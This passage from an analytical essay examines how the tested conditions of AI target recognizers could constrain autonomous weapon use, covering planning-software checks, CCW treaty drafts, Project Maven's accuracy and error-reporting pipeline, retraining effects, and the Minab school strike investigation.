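| A box, fairly well | Type of ground, mapped buildings, slopes, paved or unpaved roads |
| A clock, fairly well | Daylight, height of the sun, a curfew, the age of the information |
| A box and a clock together, roughly | Forecast weather, market-day traffic, areas where only known launcher types operate |
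| Neither | Camouflage nets, raised launch tubes, dust behind a convoy, vehicles parked close together, a failing camera, the software version |

Many of the conditions in the last row concern the target itself, and the enemy controls several of them. For example, a launcher crew can throw a net over its vehicle inside the search area and within the time limit.

Commanders can sometimes change the conditions to suit the weapon. Miller imagines a weapon that hunts tanks along a road and mistakes civilian objects for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The commander confines it to stretches far from towns, at hours when traffic is light, and sets up roadblocks to keep civilians out. Boulanin and colleagues call such steps controls on the environment. Because soldiers use the roadblocks to keep the number of civilian vehicles low, the search area and hours match the conditions for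 which the targeting model was validated much more closely.

But roadblocks need troops, and a force seldom has troops behind enemy lines, where it may most want a searching weapon. Miller also gives the tank hunter a single false alarm rate for the whole road, but the commander would need a separate rate for the edge of a town to decide how far from the town to stop the search.

Miller treats control over area and time as the minimum for lawful command, and wants further controls near towns, such as no-fire areas or human supervision. The minimum is sensible, since a commander who can't set the area and time can't apply any other limit that depends on place. Miller also quotes the government lawyer Michael Meier, who thinks a commander should first consider what the weapon was designed for and "what testing has shown the platform to be able to reliably and consistently do." Under that advice,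 a commander would consult the test report before setting the search area.

### How planning software could enforce a validity limit

Existing tools check whether a target lies in a forbidden place. To check a validity limit, the software would also need the tested conditions in a form it can compare with current data. For each condition, the testers would enter the tested range, and the force would specify where the current value comes from and how old it may be. An invented example for the launcher recognizer follows.

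| Condition | Tested range | Source of the current value | Oldest acceptable data | If outside the range or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software version | 4.2 | The weapon | Read at loading | Refuse |
| Camera angle | 30 to 50 degrees below the horizontal | Planned route | Not applicable | Refuse, and propose another height |
| Background | Farmland, unpaved roads | Map and recent images | 30 days | Require a named override |
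| Weather | No rain, snow or fog; 5 to 30 °C | Forecast | 3 hours | Require a named override |
| Nearby vehicles | No more than three within 50 m | Drone video | 30 minutes | Require a named override |
| Target types | A and B, tubes lowered, no net | Intelligence reports | 7 days | Warn |

The planner draws a box and enters a time, and the software checks each condition against the tested range across the whole area and period. Each check should return one of three results: inside the range, outside it, or unknown. Missing data should not count as a pass, because the order for that afternoon would then pass whenever nobody had looked at the road. Programmers may be tempted to let it pass anyway, since the tool will otherwise stop many plans.

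The response to a mismatch should depend on what the planner can do about it. Refusal suits a wrong software version or camera angle, because someone can correct either in minutes and has little reason not to. It suits untested ground less well, because a launcher in a village may be about to fire and the commander may have good evidence from a scout. A named override lets the attack continue if an officer with the authority accepts the mismatch. A warning, the weakest response, fits target types in this example because a week-old report can't confirm whether a crew has lowered its tubes, and requiring an override every time would achieve nothing.

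An override record should contain:

- the officer's name and the time
- each condition that failed, with the data used and their age
- the reason for going ahead and any other evidence about the target
- when the override expires

Such a record also helps establish responsibility. Miller argues that if headquarters gave a commander a wrong assessment of a weapon's reliability, investigators might hold headquarters responsible for poor training, or the commander if the commander should have known better. With the record, they could see what the software displayed before the attack and who accepted it.

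No weapon fielded in 2025 or 2026 appears to have a publicly described planning tool that works this way. Forces seem to rely more on choosing places with few civilians. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reports that autonomous weapons are already in use against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often under human supervision. It also says that the constraints on where forces may use them, and against which targets, are loosening. As they loosen, a plain search box becomes less adequate, because its safety depended on having little inside it that could confuse the recognizer.

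### When conditions change after launch

If the radio link works, the planning software can keep comparing new data with the limit and alert the operator when the drone video shows a column of refugees. The operator can then stop the search or move the search area. The weapon's permission, like a ship's wider permission during an attack, is safer if it lapses after, say, ten minutes unless the operator renews it.

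Jamming can cut that link, so Miller proposes that commanders decide beforehand what the weapon does if this happens. If the mission would be lawful without supervision, the weapon may continue. Otherwise it must stop attacking. Commanders can use the validity limit to make that choice. On a road that soldiers have closed, the conditions will probably hold for the rest of a short search. On an open road they may not, so the weapon should stop when its last permission expires.

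The weapon can check some conditions itself. Its camera can measure contrast, which falls in dust and at dusk, and its software can count nearby vehicles before an attack. The count may be unreliable because it also depends on recognition, and a detector that misses half the cars in a crowded scene will report an acceptable number. Contrast is more reliable because the software can measure it without recognizing anything.

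Changes that the weapon makes to its own mission also need a rule. If the software could enlarge the search area after finding no targets, the commander's limit would do little to restrict where the weapon attacks. Stopping early because of dust can harm the mission, but it doesn't expose anyone new to attack. The commander could therefore authorize the weapon in advance to narrow its search or end it early, while only a person could widen the area, extend the time or add a target type.

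### Old data, false assurance and routine overrides

A planning tool is only as current as its data. A map may predate a refugee camp, and a forecast made at 06:00 may miss the dust at 14:00. Treating expired data as unknown solves part of this problem, but in a fast-moving war so much of the data will have expired that the tool could hold up nearly every plan. It would help if the software showed which single update would clear a plan, since one drone flight along the road might be enough.

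False assurance is harder to prevent. A planner who sees six green marks may conclude that the attack is safe, when the marks mean only that conditions resemble the tests. The recognizer still misclassifies 3% of other vehicles as launchers. The weather mark would also have been green in the blowing dust, because nobody had listed dust. The tool could display the expected share of wrong attacks beside the marks, but that figure depends on a traffic estimate that may be poor. Planners might also examine the ground less carefully once software appears to have done it for them. A force could measure this by giving the same flawed plans to two groups of planners, only one with the tool, and counting the flaws each group finds.

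Officers can start signing overrides out of habit. Suppose that in a rainy month the software requires an override for 12 of the 20 plans a headquarters makes each day. One officer signing all 84 a week would probably stop reading the reasons. If rain accounts for 70 of them, the force should test the recognizer in rain, because a good result would remove most of the overrides and a bad one would justify refusing those plans outright. Until the test is done, a senior commander could make one decision about rain for the whole month, leaving the officer 14 cases a week to consider individually.

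These objections are serious, but they also mostly apply to plans made without the tool. A planner with a paper map uses old forecasts and overlooks dust too. The software records which data the planner used, but it also makes the plan look more precise than a paper map would.

### Treaty proposals on area, duration and target type

Several proposed international rules would make limits like these a general requirement. Talks on such rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. ICRC (2022) called for limits on target types and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, partly so that people can exercise judgment over a specific attack. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a Group of Governmental Experts on these weapons reached a similar conclusion about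 target types, duration and scope in 2023.

The group then drafted elements for a possible agreement. The 18 December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) would have states ensure that users can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of autonomous engagements. It would also confine the weapon to "a defined perimeter" and to military objects. States would use testing, training and instructions to ensure that commanders and operators understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations.

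That last provision comes closest to passing a validity limit on to users, but the draft doesn't expressly link it to the perimeter. The perimeter rule, like the time-and-area clause in Directive 3000.09, doesn't stop a state from using a weapon over a town where nobody has tested it. A lawyer could object that nobody can adequately anticipate a weapon's effects in untested conditions. The objection is good, but it depends on how much evidence "adequately" requires.

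A later draft, from July 2026, kept many of these ideas. Human Rights Watch's statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), lists restrictions on scale, target type, time, space and number of engagements, and a requirement that only a human can change the target and mission parameters. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC praised the draft's call for tests in "realistic and variable operational environments" but regretted that the draft had dropped an earlier restriction on targets. The ICRC wanted autonomous weapons used only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A tank's status rarely changes, but a civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers and lose that status before the weapon strikes.

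The restriction would make a recognizer's task easier, because a tank's military role, unlike a bus's, is usually visible. But a weapon permitted to attack only tanks will still hit a bulldozer that it misclassifies as a tank.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft dated the day before. Austria said afterwards that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Drafts from December or July are therefore not a reliable guide to the agreed wording on area and time.

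In another automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explains how the report defines these weapons. The chair distinguishes, much as Directive 3000.09 does, between a particular formation that people have chosen and a class of targets within which the system itself decides what to attack. A missile like Brimstone that searches a box for any armored vehicle would apparently fall within the definition, even though a person drew the box. Adding a laser mode might not take the missile outside the definition, which depends on what a system can do, not on its main purpose. At the same meeting, Türkiye insisted that the text created no new legal obligations and didn't require constant direct human control. Under that reading, a box and a time limit set before launch could be enough control.

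The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a binding rule. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement that left a treaty possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to the 163 states that had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

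The experts could write one sentence requiring states to keep the area and duration of each search within conditions in which they have tested the weapon. But the convention decides by consensus, and AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* points out that any single country can block an agreement.

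## Project Maven: returning field errors to the stated limits

A planning tool checks only the conditions that testers thought to list, so the invented weapon could search in blowing dust without the tool showing a mismatch. Mistakes in the field can expose such gaps, but only if somebody records them and tells the people who write the validity limit. Project Maven, the US military's best-known program for finding objects in imagery, has been running since 2017. Outsiders can see how widely forces use it, but they can see very little of how forces correct it.

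### Accuracy figures up to 2024

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Maven with a team of six to bring deep learning into military intelligence, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The name now covers both a set of recognition models and a larger piece of software. The models mark people, vehicles and buildings in drone and satellite images. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 data inputs for the people who plan and order attacks. A user can't judge from one model's validity limit how far to trust everything else on the screen.

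Published accuracy figures for the models vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and buildings a week into the first combat trials. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the program, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The most quoted figures, from 2024, are for tanks. Citing Bloomberg, York (2024) reports in the Kyiv Independent article *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* that soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and only 30% in snow.

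These accounts don't give the number of images, the false alarm rate or the software version. They also describe different tasks, so the lower figure in 2024 doesn't show that Maven got worse. It isn't clear whether the 60% includes images with snow. If a fifth of the images showed snow, the model scored 67.5% on the rest, but if none did, 60% is its score on ground without snow. York doesn't give the soldiers' score in snow, so these numbers don't show whether a unit should hand the work back to people when it snows.

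Exercises are a good place to find such errors because the organizers know what every object is. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the software scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers confirmed the choice before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* attributes the success of these exercises partly to leaders who understood the technology, military operations and contracting, and could work out solutions with the developers. Such leaders could turn a soldier's complaint about snow into a software change, but few officers have all three kinds of knowledge.

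### Wider use in 2025 and 2026

Developers have had more than two years since the 2024 figures to improve the models. The newer models may be much more accurate, but no official figure for 2025 or 2026 appears to be public.

Officials publish figures on Maven's use. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran. He also said his staff were developing algorithms and "pushing them out", but gave no schedule or error rates.

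Faster work leaves people less time to notice errors, even though more use should bring more of them to light. Manson reports, according to GZERO Media (2026), that Maven's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after large language models were added. She warns that people are becoming less able to cross-check the results.

In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, a formal program with a regular place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year. That could give units a clear place to report errors, since such a program normally has an office responsible for supporting its equipment.

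### The path of one error report

Suppose a crew using version 4.2 of the hypothetical launcher recognizer attacks a concrete pump, a truck whose folded boom looks something like launch tubes. Information about the mistake has to pass through six steps before it can help protect the next truck.

1. Notice: an analyst who reviews the video next morning sees a hose and a hopper in the wreckage.
2. Record: the analyst saves the original video with the software version, the model's score, the threshold, the camera angle, the distance and the weather. The angle was 42 degrees and the air was clear, so the attack took place inside the validity limit.
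3. Confirm: someone establishes what the truck was from ground truth, meaning evidence that doesn't depend on the recognizer, such as a close photograph or a witness.
4. Attribute: engineers run the saved video through version 4.2 again. If it returns "launcher", the model was at fault. If an intelligence file had also listed the yard as a launcher depot, bad data contributed, and if the operator ignored a low score, so did the operator.
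5. Correct: one truck gives no error rate, so testers fly over 50 concrete pumps, and the model calls 20 of them launchers. Officials immediately forbid attacks near building sites without a second source, and developers start retraining.
6. Send: every unit, planner and ally with version 4.2 receives the new limit and confirms that it has done so.

The Pentagon has general reporting systems that could carry some reports of field errors. The table gives each system's usual purpose, but how units use them for Maven is not public.

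| Step | Existing US route | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Battle damage assessment, in which analysts judge what a strike did | The analyst may ask only whether the weapon destroyed the target, and take the target's identity for granted |
| Record | Mission reports and stored video | The files may lack the software version, score and threshold |
| Confirm | Civilian harm assessments and command investigations | They look for harm, so a wrongly identified empty truck may not qualify |
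| Attribute | Product Quality Deficiency Reports, which units file on faulty equipment | A model known to be wrong 3% of the time doesn't look faulty when it is wrong once |
| Correct | The program office and the testers | Developers may retrain without anyone narrowing the limit in the meantime |
| Send | The Joint Lessons Learned Information System, safety messages and revised manuals | A lesson in a database binds nobody and helps only those who look for it |

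The second step needs automatic recording, because a tired crew won't fill in eight fields after every flight. US commanders declined data recorders for Patriot in 1991 because they feared the recorders would shut the system down, but a recognizer's software can save its inputs with little risk if it has the storage.

Attribution is the step most open to self-interest. A person approves each target, so an investigator can nearly always call a mistake human error and leave the model alone. The developer also has a reason to prefer that answer. Running the saved video through the model again is a useful check on both, though it can't show whether the operator had a realistic chance of catching the mistake.

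The last step requires someone with the authority to give orders. Civil aviation uses airworthiness directives for this. A weapon safety rule under Directive 3000.09 could serve a similar purpose if the safety authority received the error reports.

### Strikes that nobody investigates

Field reports undercount errors because people look for a mistake only when they suspect one. Suppose a force makes 1,000 strikes on objects that a recognizer identified, and 100 of them hit the wrong object. Investigators examine 20 of those 100 and 10 of the correct strikes, and confirm 15 errors. Dividing those 15 errors by all 1,000 strikes gives an error rate of 1.5%, when the true rate is 10%. Dividing them by the 30 investigations gives 50%, which is too high because investigators chose cases that looked suspicious.

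The undercount also varies by location. If the model is wrong 8% of the time in both towns and desert, but officials learn of half the errors in towns and one in twenty in the desert, the recorded rates will be 4% and 0.4%. The force might then restrict the recognizer in towns and relax the rules in the desert, although the true error rate is the same in both. Developers who retrain on the confirmed errors will also improve the model mainly in the places that investigators can reach.

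*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike that shows how hard it can be to classify a case. In 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told NPR that they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's role became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

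This strike was therefore not an error in the official count. Even if Barakat's account is right, the software had correctly found a vehicle, and the mistake was in judging who was inside. An error report would need to record detection and judgment separately, or engineers might retrain a model that had worked as designed.

Shabibi also examined Maven's early use in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. The article's title goes further and links Maven's introduction to increased harm. A rise in harm doesn't by itself show that the software was the cause, since commanders may also have ordered more strikes or accepted more risk. The number of strikes that Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is still classified, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate per strike.

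The best remedy is to investigate a random sample of strikes, whether or not anyone has complained. A 5% sample of the 13,000 targets in Iran would be 650 strikes. If each took ten hours to investigate, 20 analysts working ten-hour days would need about a month. Some cases would remain unresolved, and the force should report them as such. If the analysts settled 450 cases and found 27 errors, the share of wrong strikes in the sample could be anywhere from 4% to 35%, depending on the other 200. Reporting that range would be more honest than reporting 6%, which assumes that the unresolved strikes resemble the resolved ones.

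A sample of strikes leaves out the launchers that the model missed. Reviewers would have to search a random selection of images in which the model marked nothing to count those.

The Pentagon has recently cut its civilian harm staff instead of adding to it. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched a program to reduce civilian harm in 2022 and ended it in 2025. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites people with direct knowledge who said that cuts across several of the civilian harm teams left fewer than 20 people. Working through the invented sample would occupy all of them.

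### How retraining moves a limit in both directions

After the concrete pump error, developers train version 4.3 on pictures of building sites and on images of snow that another unit has collected. Testers then compare the two versions. The results below are invented.

| Condition | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 | What happens to the old limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers detected on dry farmland | 92% | 87% | Too generous: it permits use that now fails the 90% requirement |
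| Launchers detected on snowy farmland | Not tested | 93% | Too strict: it forbids use that now works |
| Concrete pumps called launchers | 40% | 4% | The ban near building sites may no longer be needed |

The loss on dry farmland is plausible because training changes the whole network. Similarly, Shaya found that adding images from one viewing angle lowered the score at another. A force that tested only the reported fault would see errors on pumps fall from 40% to 4% and send out a model that had become worse at its main job.

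So each new version needs a test in every condition that the old limit permits, with enough images to detect a decline. A model that still detects 92% of launchers would score 86% or lower on about one in ten tests of 50 images, so a test that small can't distinguish a real decline from chance. Testers also have to withhold some of the field errors from the developers. They should divide the errors by incident, because two frames from the same video are nearly identical, and a model trained on one will do well on the other.

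Each result then has to be linked to the version of the software that produced it. The version number should change whenever the network, the threshold or any image processing changes, and each saved detection should include it. Because several contractors supply Maven's algorithms, a single number for the whole platform would not be enough. The force should also keep the old version ready, so that units can return to it if the new one fails.

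Software updates rarely reach every drone at once. If 35 of 60 drones have version 4.3 and headquarters announces that the recognizer now works in snow, the other 25 crews may use version 4.2 in snow, where nobody has tested it. A wider limit should therefore take effect on each drone only after the new version is installed, and the planning tool should read the version number from the drone itself. A narrower limit should go out immediately, ahead of the software.

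### Combat footage in Ukraine

War also creates conditions that testers would not have listed. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven's algorithms struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off, and that training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labeled images. York reports that Lt. Gen. Christopher Donahue, who commanded the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, called the war in Ukraine "our laboratory".

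Ukraine's drone developers can correct errors more quickly. Crews film their attacks, often with a second drone overhead to record the result, and developers use combat footage to train recognition software. The footage shows the vehicles, camouflage and weather that the next crew will face. When the enemy starts welding cages onto its tanks, developers receive pictures of the cages as soon as crews begin attacking those tanks.

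But the footage is also a biased sample, because it mostly shows what crews decided to attack. It includes many tanks and few of the tractors that crews correctly left alone, so developers also need ordinary surveillance video to train a model. Developers can also improve a model through fast updates without stating its limits. Ukraine does not appear to have published error rates by version, so outsiders can't check how much each update helped.

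Ukraine can also accept a model that works only along its own front. But The Wire China reports that the Maven Smart System is now part of every US military command and in use around the world. A version retrained for Ukrainian snow might reach an analyst watching the South China Sea, who would need to know whether anyone had tested it in that region.

### The investigation of the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike on an elementary school in the southern town of Minab killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In May Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that the investigation was nearly finished and that it was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). *Pentagon plans to hold report on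 Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, reports that a Pentagon official still described the investigation as ongoing in October. No report appears to have been published by early December.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike amounted to a war crime, and that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. No published official finding attributes the strike to a recognizer or any other model.

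Further details come from unnamed officials and may be incomplete. According to the Los Angeles Times, the officials said the main intelligence database still listed the site as a military facility. They said an analyst had recorded changes there in 2019 in a system not connected to that database. If so, someone had noticed the error seven years earlier, but the correction never reached the people choosing targets. Retraining a recognizer would not have helped, because the mistake was in the database.

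The same officials said that some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, because users can expect a check that the software was never meant to perform. A sentence in the manual such as "Maven does not check whether a database entry is current" would correct that belief.

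According to a person familiar with the work, Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these functions have already caught some. We can't tell from those catches how many outdated entries the functions miss. Testers could find out by planting 200 entries known to be wrong and counting how many the software flags. Until someone does so, the new functions may encourage the same excessive trust. NDTV reports that the revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 already warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. But a planner can't learn from such a general warning which checks the software leaves undone.

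A provision in the House committee's defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final version of its report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft contains similar language. The House deadline would start only when the Pentagon declared the report complete.
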